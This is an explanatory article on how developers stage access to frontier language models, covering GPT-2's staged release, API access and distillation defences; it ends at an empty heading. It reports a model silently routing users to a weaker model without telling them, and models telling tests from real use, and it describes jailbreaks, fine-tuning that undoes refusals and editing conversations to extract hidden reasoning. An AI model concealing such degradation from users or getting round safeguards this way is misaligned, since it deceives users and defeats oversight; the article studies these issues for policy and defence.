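# Staged access and pre-release testing of frontier language models: how developers have justified who gets what, and when

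## What does it mean to release a language model in stages?

Staged release means making an AI model available in steps, with time between them to learn how people use it and what goes wrong. The last step is usually general availability, when any ordinary customer can use the model. Developers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have released models this way in one form or another since 2019. They also commonly test a model before launch, and some reserve its riskiest abilities for customers they have vetted. These decisions matter most for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at the time, because nobody has yet seen what the public will do with them.

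### Weights and APIs

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to write, translate, summarise and answer questions. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record these strengths are the model's weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the network gets something wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The finished model is stored as a large file of numbers. Anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help, and can also train it further on new examples, a process called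 fine-tuning.

A developer can let outsiders use the model in two basic ways. It can publish the weights for download, which makes the model "open-weight". (Many people say "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that this term traditionally covers the code and data too, which many "open" AI releases leave out.) Or it can keep the weights on servers it controls and offer an application programming interface, or API, through which customers' software sends requests and receives answers. A chatbot website works in much the same way, except that people type their requests into a web page. Customers of either service can use the model but never hold a copy of it. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) likens this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

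Whether developers host a model or release its weights determines which safeguards remain. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and that training is part of the weights. They also add safeguards on their own servers, including input and output filters, user accounts, request limits, and logs that staff can search for abuse. A downloaded model comes without these server-side safeguards. It keeps the trained refusals, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of harmful training examples can undo them.

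A developer cannot take back weights it has released. Hosting websites can delete the file, which puts off many casual users, but people who already have a copy can keep it, alter it and pass it on. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could retrain these two open-weight models for harm, and that it would then have no way to add safeguards or revoke access. With an API, the operator can fix the model for every customer by changing it on its own servers, close an account, or withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

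API control also has limits, because cutting off access only prevents future use. Customers keep the answers they already have, and some may have used them to train a smaller "student" model that imitates the original. Bengio and colleagues note that this technique, called distillation, can spread the abilities of closed models as well as open ones.

Published weights are also less accessible than they sound. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model with 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model fills 405 gigabytes of graphics memory before it processes any text. That requires at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 in total. At the original two bytes per weight, it requires 810 gigabytes and eleven chips. Renting the hardware is often more practical, and some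 small distilled models run on a personal computer. The expense hinders amateur criminals and university laboratories alike. But it prevents less misuse than it seems to because, as Tse and colleagues describe, one well-equipped group can strip the safeguards from a model and republish it for everyone else.

### From fully closed to fully open

A developer can keep a model secret, let anyone download it, or choose one of several arrangements in between. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access.

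| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; they may not know the model exists | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system as time passes | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | Type requests into the developer's own website or app | ChatGPT (OpenAI) |
| Cloud-based or API | Connect their own software to the model, sometimes fine-tune it remotely | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
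| Downloadable | Run and alter the model themselves, without necessarily seeing its training data or other components | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Download everything, including training data and code | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

More open release makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study a model but harder for anyone to control the risks, while more closed release concentrates power in the few organisations rich enough to build such systems. Solaiman treats gating, the selection of who gets access, as a further choice that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or downloads. Gated downloads are prone to leaks because researchers share files within their circles. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

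In the table, "staged" is the only level that describes how access changes over time. The others, such as "hosted" and "downloadable", describe how much access people have at a given moment. Bengio and colleagues leave "staged" out of their version of the scale, which has seven levels, including a separate one for fine-tuning through an API. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) likewise separates the questions of which part of a system a developer shares, who receives it, and whether access widens or narrows later. Seen this way, staged release is movement along the scale, which the developer can pause or reverse until it publishes the weights.

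### Four things a developer can stage

The term "staged release" has become vaguer with use. According to the forum post *Staged release*, it originally meant publishing the weights of a weaker version before those of the full model. For models available only through an API, the term has no precise definition, but it generally means limiting the release at first and using that period to find and fix problems. The developer can limit the model itself, who can use it, which abilities it offers, or how many tools and how much independence it has.

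The oldest form of staged release is to start with a smaller or weaker version of the model. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, publishing four sizes over nine months. Any problems that appear early then involve a less capable model. But a small version may be harmless only because it lacks the ability that makes the large one worrying, so its clean record is weak evidence about the large one. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards grows with scale.

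A developer can also offer the full model to a few people first. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026 that it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners would get access in the meantime. A small group is easier to monitor, and defenders can use the head start to fix security flaws. Tse and colleagues present this release as an example of good practice, though Z.ai co-developed their framework and employs some of the framework's contributors.

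Blocking particular abilities is a separate decision, because it can apply to people who already have the model. In the same launch, Z.ai kept sensitive exploit features for vetted partners and added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests while still supporting legitimate defensive testing, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A programme that gives vetted users a version with some safeguards relaxed is called trusted access. Developers often block abilities on a hosted model with a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and stops those it classifies as dangerous. They test these safeguards by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Among other things, testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak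 unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour.

Developers can also stage a model's access to tools. In a plain chat window, a model produces text, and a person has to act on it. Software known as scaffolding lets the same model browse the web, run commands, keep notes and work through a long task by itself. A model set up this way is called an AI agent. A coding model might at first only suggest changes for a programmer to approve, then gain permission to run commands some months later. *Staged release* tentatively recommends launching frontier models without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding. Limits on scaffolding are hard to enforce because customers normally write it themselves, though one commenter on the post suggests that rate limits, monitoring and terms of service could still rule out some forms.

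### Misuse and misalignment

Developers restrict models because of two dangers, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm done by a person who uses the model as a tool. Misalignment is a model pursuing aims or taking actions that its developer and user did not authorise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, distinguishes the two by who the adversary is. In misuse the adversary is the user, such as a hacker who gets the model's help in attacking critical infrastructure, while in misalignment it is the AI system, such as one that gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny although it "knows" they are wrong. The paper defines misalignment somewhat more narrowly than usual, covering only harm that the system causes knowingly, in a broad sense of the word.

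A measure against misuse may do nothing about misalignment, and vice versa. Vetting customers keeps out hackers, but a misaligned model can misbehave just as badly when an honest, vetted engineer is using it. A classifier that looks for dangerous requests won't flag a request to tidy up a database, even if the model then does something else. Conversely, a perfectly obedient model offers no protection against a user with bad intentions.

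Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making models follow human intentions plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because people can carry out a harmful plan with an AI system only if it reliably does what they want. Their argument concerns hypothetical systems that outperform humans at virtually all intellectual work, but they suggest that a milder tradeoff between alignment and the risk of misuse might exist for present models. They also hold that this tradeoff is not inevitable, since in principle some methods of alignment would not add to that risk.

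Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring and access controls against both misuse and misaligned models. Controls against misuse limit who can use the model, while those against misalignment limit what the model itself can reach, as a company would limit an untrusted insider. They treat mistakes, in which a system causes harm without realising it, as a separate risk. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a line because it lacked the information that the line needed maintenance. Staged deployment is one of four remedies they list for such mistakes.

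### What a restriction costs

Many of the abilities that worry developers are dual use: they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. eWeek reported that Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source software projects alongside GLM-5.3. Maintainers need to know about such flaws to repair them, but criminals could use the same knowledge to break in, so blocking a model from finding vulnerabilities stops both groups from using it for this.

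Each restriction prevents some good as well as some harm. Keeping weights private makes it harder to strip out safeguards, but it also rules out some of the research that examines models' internals for signs of trouble, and it excludes hospitals or firms that must keep sensitive data on their own premises. Solaiman warns that filters blocking socially sensitive topics can end up blocking whole identity groups.

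Before a model is released, nobody knows how much harm or benefit it will bring. The relevant measure of harm is marginal uplift, the help a model gives a wrongdoer beyond what existing tools, including other models, already provide. Estimating it requires predicting how people will use a system they have not yet seen. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testing may miss a dangerous ability. They add that a series of releases, each adding a little risk, can together create a large one. The benefits are no easier to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they had to infer a likely value from research on open science and open-source software.

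Some developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Staging gives developers better evidence before the widest release, but it makes legitimate users wait. *Staged release* argues that a pause before wider release is almost unnecessary for a developer that tests thoroughly, leaves a margin for error, builds safeguards that withstand attack and monitors use well, but that it matters more where testing and monitoring are poor. The post also expresses doubt that any laboratory was yet doing all of those things very well.

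## Why was GPT-2 held back, and what did the delay show?

The first well-known staged release of a language model began on 14 February 2019, when the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2 and declined to publish it in full. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given the opening lines of an article, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for a page or more, though it usually took a few tries. OpenAI estimated in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that about half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit. The model could do badly on technical topics, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

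GPT-2 came in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI at first withheld the largest model, the training data and the training code. Over the next nine months it published the weights of all four models, smallest first.

| 2019 | Parameters | Published around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and part of the training data |
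| August | 774 million | A technical report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI's early posts put the three smaller sizes at 117, 345 and 762 million.)

### The argument for waiting

OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and send spam and phishing messages. People already did all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that automating it would make it much cheaper.

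OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-2 before it planned to release the model in stages. In February it called the decision an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it introduced the term "staged release" for publishing smaller versions first and waiting between releases, and gave a fuller justification. It argued that larger models are more useful to wrongdoers because they produce coherent text more easily. Experience with a smaller model would help developers judge the risks of the next one, and the pauses would give researchers time to study the models and the public time to discuss them.

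The argument also depends on nobody else publishing an equivalent model in the meantime. OpenAI acknowledged in February that some researchers could reproduce its results. It claimed only that withholding the model would initially limit how many organisations could do so and leave more time for debate.

### Were the larger versions more dangerous?

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, one of OpenAI's research partners, tested whether readers would believe GPT-2's text. In their first survey, described in *Not Your Father's Bots* (*Foreign Affairs*, reprinted in *Majalla*), they gave GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a New York Times story about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, generated 20 continuations and picked the three most convincing. Then they showed 500 people the same two paragraphs, followed by either one of the three synthetic texts or the rest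 of the real story. Of those who read the real story, 83% found it credible, compared with 58% to 72% of those who read a synthetic version, depending on the text.

In August, OpenAI cited the 72% score among the results that made it more cautious about releasing models. But that score belonged to the highest-rated of three texts, which the researchers had already picked from 20. The texts came from the 355-million-parameter version, which anyone could download by then. The survey showed what a propagandist willing to sort through outputs could do with a public model, but not how much a larger model would add.

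The methodological appendix to the Cornell study (2020) describes later surveys of about 500 people each for the larger 774-million- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions. Some of these surveys used a one-sentence prompt to make the task harder. The researchers again removed the stories with the most obvious errors, including one that switched from North Korea to a recipe for Easter cake.

In November OpenAI published Cornell's comparison of three sizes of GPT-2, in which readers rated the credibility of the models' text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Most of the gain came with the 774-million version, which had been public since August, and OpenAI treated the small further gain as a reason to release the full model. The scores may understate the difference between the models, because a larger model produces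 usable text more reliably. Having fewer drafts to throw away could matter more to a spammer than a fraction of a point in credibility.

Readers can also find a story credible without changing their minds. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) found that reading the synthetic stories did little to change people's views on policy, which weakens the case for withholding the model. The study was not fully independent, because Brundage worked for OpenAI, which had given the researchers early access under a non-disclosure agreement.

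Stronger evidence of persuasion came with GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. A brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) describes an experiment that compared articles by GPT-3 with propaganda written by people. The researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the main point of the original propaganda article and had it write three articles on each topic. They concluded that foreign actors could use AI to generate persuasive propaganda. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but they fit the view that a large increase in scale brings more danger. They do not show that the step from 774 million parameters to 1.5 billion mattered much.

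### Could the small versions stand in for the large one?

OpenAI looked for signs of how people might misuse the model. Its technical report, published in August and updated in November, sorts malicious actors into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier consists of amateurs with few resources, who may be ideologically motivated or just curious. The middle tier consists of people with enough programming skill to build a malicious product, such as a spam tool. The top tier consists of advanced persistent threats, the security term for well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored hackers.

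Amateurs and moderately skilled programmers often discuss their plans in public, so OpenAI monitored online forums where people coordinate abuse and disinformation. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who seemed to understand little about machine learning, and such talk had declined by the May release. State-sponsored groups are much harder to observe, and OpenAI left most of the work of monitoring them to governments and specialist companies.

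The talk on these forums concerned only the smaller versions, and a spammer who got gibberish from the 124-million-parameter version might have tried again with a larger one. For the May release, OpenAI also considered other factors, including how easily each size generated coherent text, how likely others were to replicate the model, demand for beneficial uses and expert advice. But it gave none of them a weight or a cut-off, so outsiders could not tell what finding would have stopped the next release. In August it said only that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plan to publish the full model.

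OpenAI learnt more about the full model by sharing it privately with partners, under agreements that limited them to non-commercial use. Four research groups analysed it before the public could download it. Cornell studied how susceptible readers were to disinformation, the University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after someone had fine-tuned the model on specialised text. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material. These versions could generate propaganda for each ideology, which showed that extremists could use the model this way but not that any had done so.

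The partners needed time and access to the large model, so much of their research would have been possible even if OpenAI had published nothing until November. Their work is therefore better evidence for early private access than for releasing models in order of size.

### Did the delay help anyone prepare?

The most obvious way to prepare was to build programs that recognise machine-written text. In May OpenAI published about 250,000 samples for each combination of model size and generation setting, so that researchers could study the large model's output without having the model. In November it released its own detector, built by training RoBERTa, an existing model for analysing text, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. The detector caught about 95% of the machine-written text.

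That was well short of the 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy that OpenAI thought a working system would need. Accuracy must be this high because most text online is genuine. Suppose that 10,000 of a million posts are synthetic and that a detector judges 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag 9,500 synthetic posts, but also 49,500 genuine ones, so about five out of six flagged posts will be genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, it will flag 9,990 synthetic posts and only 990 genuine ones.

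OpenAI also found that larger models' output was harder to detect, that accuracy depended heavily on how the text was generated, and that fine-tuning the model reduced accuracy further. It concluded that detectors would have to be combined with human judgement and metadata (information about where a text came from). Publishing the detector also risked letting people practise evading it. The nine-month delay produced useful research on the problem but no dependable solution.

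Some critics thought the delay had made preparation harder. Vanya Cohen, who had just finished a master's degree at Brown University, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best available tools for detecting their own output.

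*OpenGPT-2* (2019), by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, described how two master's students, including Cohen, had already replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 with no experience in language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and rebuilt the training data from links that Reddit users had voted up. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000. Their model predicted text about as well as the original on most of the standard datasets. They published the weights in August, shortly after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version.

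Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a model of the same size even earlier. His *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) reports that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project, with free use of Google's specialised chips for the expensive part. He had already published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million-parameter version, and planned to release the full-size one on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but he never released it. His *Addendum* concedes that the replica would have had less impact than the original, but cites the concern that others could use it as a shortcut to a stronger model.

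By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. The barrier was low for capable researchers, although both student projects depended on help from Google that a spammer could not count on. OpenAI's modest claim from February holds up fairly well, since nobody published a full-size equivalent for about six months. After the Brown release, however, OpenAI's delay could do little to keep such a model from the public. Barriers based on cost also fall with time. By May 2024, training the smallest GPT-2 from scratch cost about $20, as Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*.

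### Little misuse, and no way to tell why

In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no malicious code, instructions for misuse or actual cases.

The delay may have prevented harm by giving people time to prepare. But the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, in which case OpenAI would have found the same absence of misuse if it had published everything in February. Skilled groups may also have misused GPT-2, or a replica, without anyone noticing. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat and that motivated actors could build such models themselves. All three explanations predict that a laboratory watching public forums would find very little misuse, so finding little does not support one over the others.

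Measuring the effect of the delay would have required a comparison, such as a similar model whose developer released it all at once. Watching what happened after November would not have been enough, because rare misuse would have fit both the supporters' view that the preparation had worked and the critics' view that there had never been much to prepare for.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later treated the episode partly as a lesson about timing. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark's comparison with financial markets, where a trader can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Clark called this a big problem for people who use imagined future risks to justify policy in the present. GPT-2 fits that description because the fear of cheap synthetic propaganda was reasonable, but the evidence for it was much stronger for a later model.

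### Publicity or precedent?

A day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) described a largely negative reaction to the decision among language researchers, some of whom accused OpenAI of seeking media attention. Howard set out the case for release because it had received less careful thought, though he did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. He agreed that judging potential misuse required people from several fields and knowledge of their history.

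The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published essays on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* noted that the decision had prompted a flurry of press coverage about AI research becoming too dangerous to release. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people relied on social media more than ever. It rejected the comparison with Photoshop for the same reasons.

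OpenAI answered the charge of publicity-seeking by saying it wanted to set a precedent. Clark told MIT Technology Review that anyone who hoped to build artificial general intelligence would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them where none existed. OpenAI's conduct in November fits this account. Other developers had released larger models since August, so the original reason for waiting had mostly gone, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

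If the staged release was meant as practice, the lack of misuse does not count against it. But in February OpenAI had said it was withholding the model because of concerns about malicious uses, and the public took that as a warning. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might help later projects by showing that the option existed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

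GPT-2's release had some success as a precedent. Grover's developers adopted a staged release, the AI company Hugging Face held back a large model of its own, and the startup AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator that matched the public sizes of GPT-2 and Grover. The Partnership on AI, an industry and research association to which OpenAI belonged, began a project on publication norms. OpenAI changed its approach with its next model, GPT-3. It began offering access through an API in 2020 and never published the weights.

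## Why did developers sell access through an API instead of publishing the weights?

OpenAI launched its API on 11 June 2020 with models from the GPT-3 family. Customers' software sent text, often a few worked examples of a task, and the model continued it. In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling this service instead of publishing the weights. The income would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were too large and expensive for most organisations to run, so an API would make them available to smaller businesses. OpenAI could also respond to misuse, because it could change who had access to an API after launch but could not take back published weights.

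Of these reasons, only commercial interest and safety explain why OpenAI kept the weights private. It could have served small businesses through an API while also publishing the weights. But other companies could then have hosted GPT-3 and undercut OpenAI's prices, and people could have misused it without OpenAI seeing. Both reasons favoured the same decision, so the decision alone does not show how much each counted.

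### From approving customers to monitoring them

OpenAI could not foresee every consequence of launching the API, so it started with a private beta for customers it chose. Early users included Reddit, the study-tool company Quizlet and the Middlebury Institute, whose researchers had studied extremist uses of GPT-2. Tens of thousands of people applied to a separate programme for academics, which began with very few places.

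Customers could not offer an application to the public until it passed OpenAI's production review. OpenAI considered whether the application was a kind of use it supported, how open-ended and risky it was, who would use it, and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI cut off applications that caused physical, emotional or psychological harm, for example through harassment, spam or astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigning), and those that did too little to limit misuse by their users.

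OpenAI preferred constrained applications to open-ended ones, which let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt and so would suit a spammer. Customers could constrain an application by limiting its topics or the length of its answers, filtering the output, or having a person check it. Shevlane gives the example of a chatbot that answers only questions about mathematics. The customer's software inserts each question into a template of sample questions and answers, including a question about an American election followed by a polite refusal. This was meant to get GPT-3 to continue the pattern and refuse other off-topic questions too. OpenAI could see the prompts that reached its servers, so in theory it could notice if the customer later dropped the restriction.

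OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list in November 2021, saying that progress on safeguards had made this possible. Developers in supported countries could now sign up and start experimenting immediately. OpenAI offered customers a free content filter, monitored for misuse and published a list of prohibited content that included hate, harassment, political campaigning, spam and malware. It banned adult content because its system could not reliably distinguish harmful from acceptable material. OpenAI still reviewed apps before they went live, but because developers no longer needed approval to try the model, it depended more on catching abuse after they had joined.

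### The argument for structured access

Shevlane turned this practice into a general argument for structured access, which means offering a model's abilities through a controlled interface so that the developer can limit and monitor their use, and withdraw access. The argument starts from the fact that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use without having a copy. A developer that controls only the information has no good option with a dual-use model, because users who know too little cannot run it at all and those who know enough can run it for any purpose.

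Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive output. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users couldn't run it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. An interface avoids this problem by letting people use the tool without the information they would need to rebuild it. Shevlane compares this arrangement to laboratories that print DNA to order, which must screen orders because a customer might want to make a weapon.

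The argument holds only if the provider can detect misuse from its servers, can withdraw access in time, and has reason to enforce its own rules. It also requires that nobody else has published equivalent weights.

Providers can detect some misuse. OpenAI (2024) described how it worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It pointed out that the hackers could have run published weights on their own hardware without contacting OpenAI. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They ranged from a network of fake dating apps to systems for monitoring dissidents.

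A list of cases that a provider caught cannot show how many it missed. Attackers can break a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and spread them over many accounts. Payment details, network addresses and the timing of traffic across accounts can help the provider spot this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless on its own but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. This kind of detection suits large operations, but someone who needs a single dangerous answer leaves no such pattern.

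Withdrawing access also works better against some users than others. Anthropic found commercial resellers running large networks of fraudulent accounts that replaced each banned account with a new one. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at the same time. A defender of APIs can reply that the provider can also change the model or the interface for everyone at once. That helps against a hacker who needs the model throughout a long operation. But if one answer is enough to do harm, withdrawing access comes too late, and the provider has to block the answer itself.

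Restricting an API does little good if people can download an equally capable model elsewhere. Meta released a downloadable model of GPT-3's size, OPT-175B, within two years of the API's launch, and the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only months. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that frontier models' abilities would eventually spread widely. It argued that a delay is still useful if defenders use it to prepare, for example by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access or by improving the screening of DNA orders. It compared the delay to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until others have had time to fix it.

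A provider that earns money from its customers has a reason to overlook violations of its rules. Shevlane acknowledges that the provider's own incentives may not be enough and suggests outside oversight. Governments could regulate access to AI much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, or an independent organisation could host many developers' models and decide who may use which abilities.

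Providers may also enforce rules too eagerly when the rules protect their business. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling users. Anthropic cited national security and its ban on using Claude to build competing AI systems, a ban it called standard in the industry. After researchers complained, Anthropic apologised and began telling users whenever this happened. The practice was known only because Anthropic had disclosed it in a 319-page safety document.

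### Leaks, fine-tuning and distillation

A developer can control a model through an API only while the weights stay on the server. When Stable Diffusion's weights leaked after 12 days, Stability AI mainly lost the time it had set aside for preparation, because it had intended to publish the weights anyway. If a developer never meant to publish, a single leak would permanently end its control over that version of the model.

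Providers weaken the safeguards of API access when they let customers fine-tune models, because this training can undo a model's refusals. OpenAI's API let customers train models on their own examples from the start. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which even well-meaning users accidentally weakened safeguards, and standard tests did not always reveal it. Shevlane proposes that customers fine-tune indirectly, with the developer vetting each proposed change. An API provider can inspect the training examples and test the altered model, which it cannot do once customers have downloaded the weights. But it still has to notice examples that look harmless but have harmful effects.

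Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, does not require access to the weights. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. A rival can distil a developer's model by buying access and asking a very large number of questions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this in violation of its terms. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

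Shevlane had suggested limiting how many requests each user can make, but that may not be enough. These figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. Later traffic was more concentrated. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or over 800 each.

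American security agencies made similar accusations in September. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies, including Z.ai, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. According to the agencies, Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. If so, a competitor was training on data from Anthropic's most capable generally available model within about three months of its release.

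It is harder to tell how much the copying achieved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure the role of distillation across China's AI industry. Counts of exchanges do not show how good the rival models would have been without them. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it cites these campaigns to argue for restricting exports of the advanced chips that its Chinese competitors need.

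Still, distillation can weaken structured access. Anthropic warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If the distilled model's developer publishes its weights, selling access to the closed model will have helped create an open alternative that makes the closed model's restrictions less useful.

### What Anthropic did about distillation

In February Anthropic said it had built classifiers to recognise distillation traffic, shared technical evidence with other laboratories and cloud companies, and tightened checks on the educational, security-research and startup accounts that distillers most often exploited. It said it was also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. Fable 5 launched in June with a classifier that sent suspected distillation requests to a weaker model.

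The next step was to protect the model's reasoning. Current models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, and a student model can learn more from those steps than from the answer alone. Anthropic encrypts these steps, but customers' software has to send the encrypted record back with each new message so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers found they could get Claude to print its reasoning in readable form by editing earlier parts of the conversation.

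Anthropic's API now checks that the earlier messages, instructions and tools match those that produced the reasoning. If they do not, it returns an error or, if the customer prefers, removes the reasoning and continues. Anthropic first applied the check to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse, and then to every account using its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can now use it. This makes it harder for banned distillers to continue from a new account.

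Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same range as a 10- to 100-fold fall in extracted reasoning. However, Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and distillers can still train on Claude's ordinary answers.

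OpenAI took similar measures after it discovered a campaign that had begun by early July. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated its models into reproducing their hidden reasoning, without breaking its encryption. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that student models trained on the exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security tasks than those trained on summaries.

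These defences also burden legitimate customers. Some of Anthropic's customers have to rewrite software that shortens long conversations or changes tools partway through, and removing the reasoning can make requests much more expensive. O'Shei objects that the intermediate steps often give the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong, so hiding them may let it run longer before anyone intervenes. The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. If a provider suspected a customer by mistake, that customer would get worse answers without knowing why, much as some users of Fable 5 did in June.

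### The case for open weights

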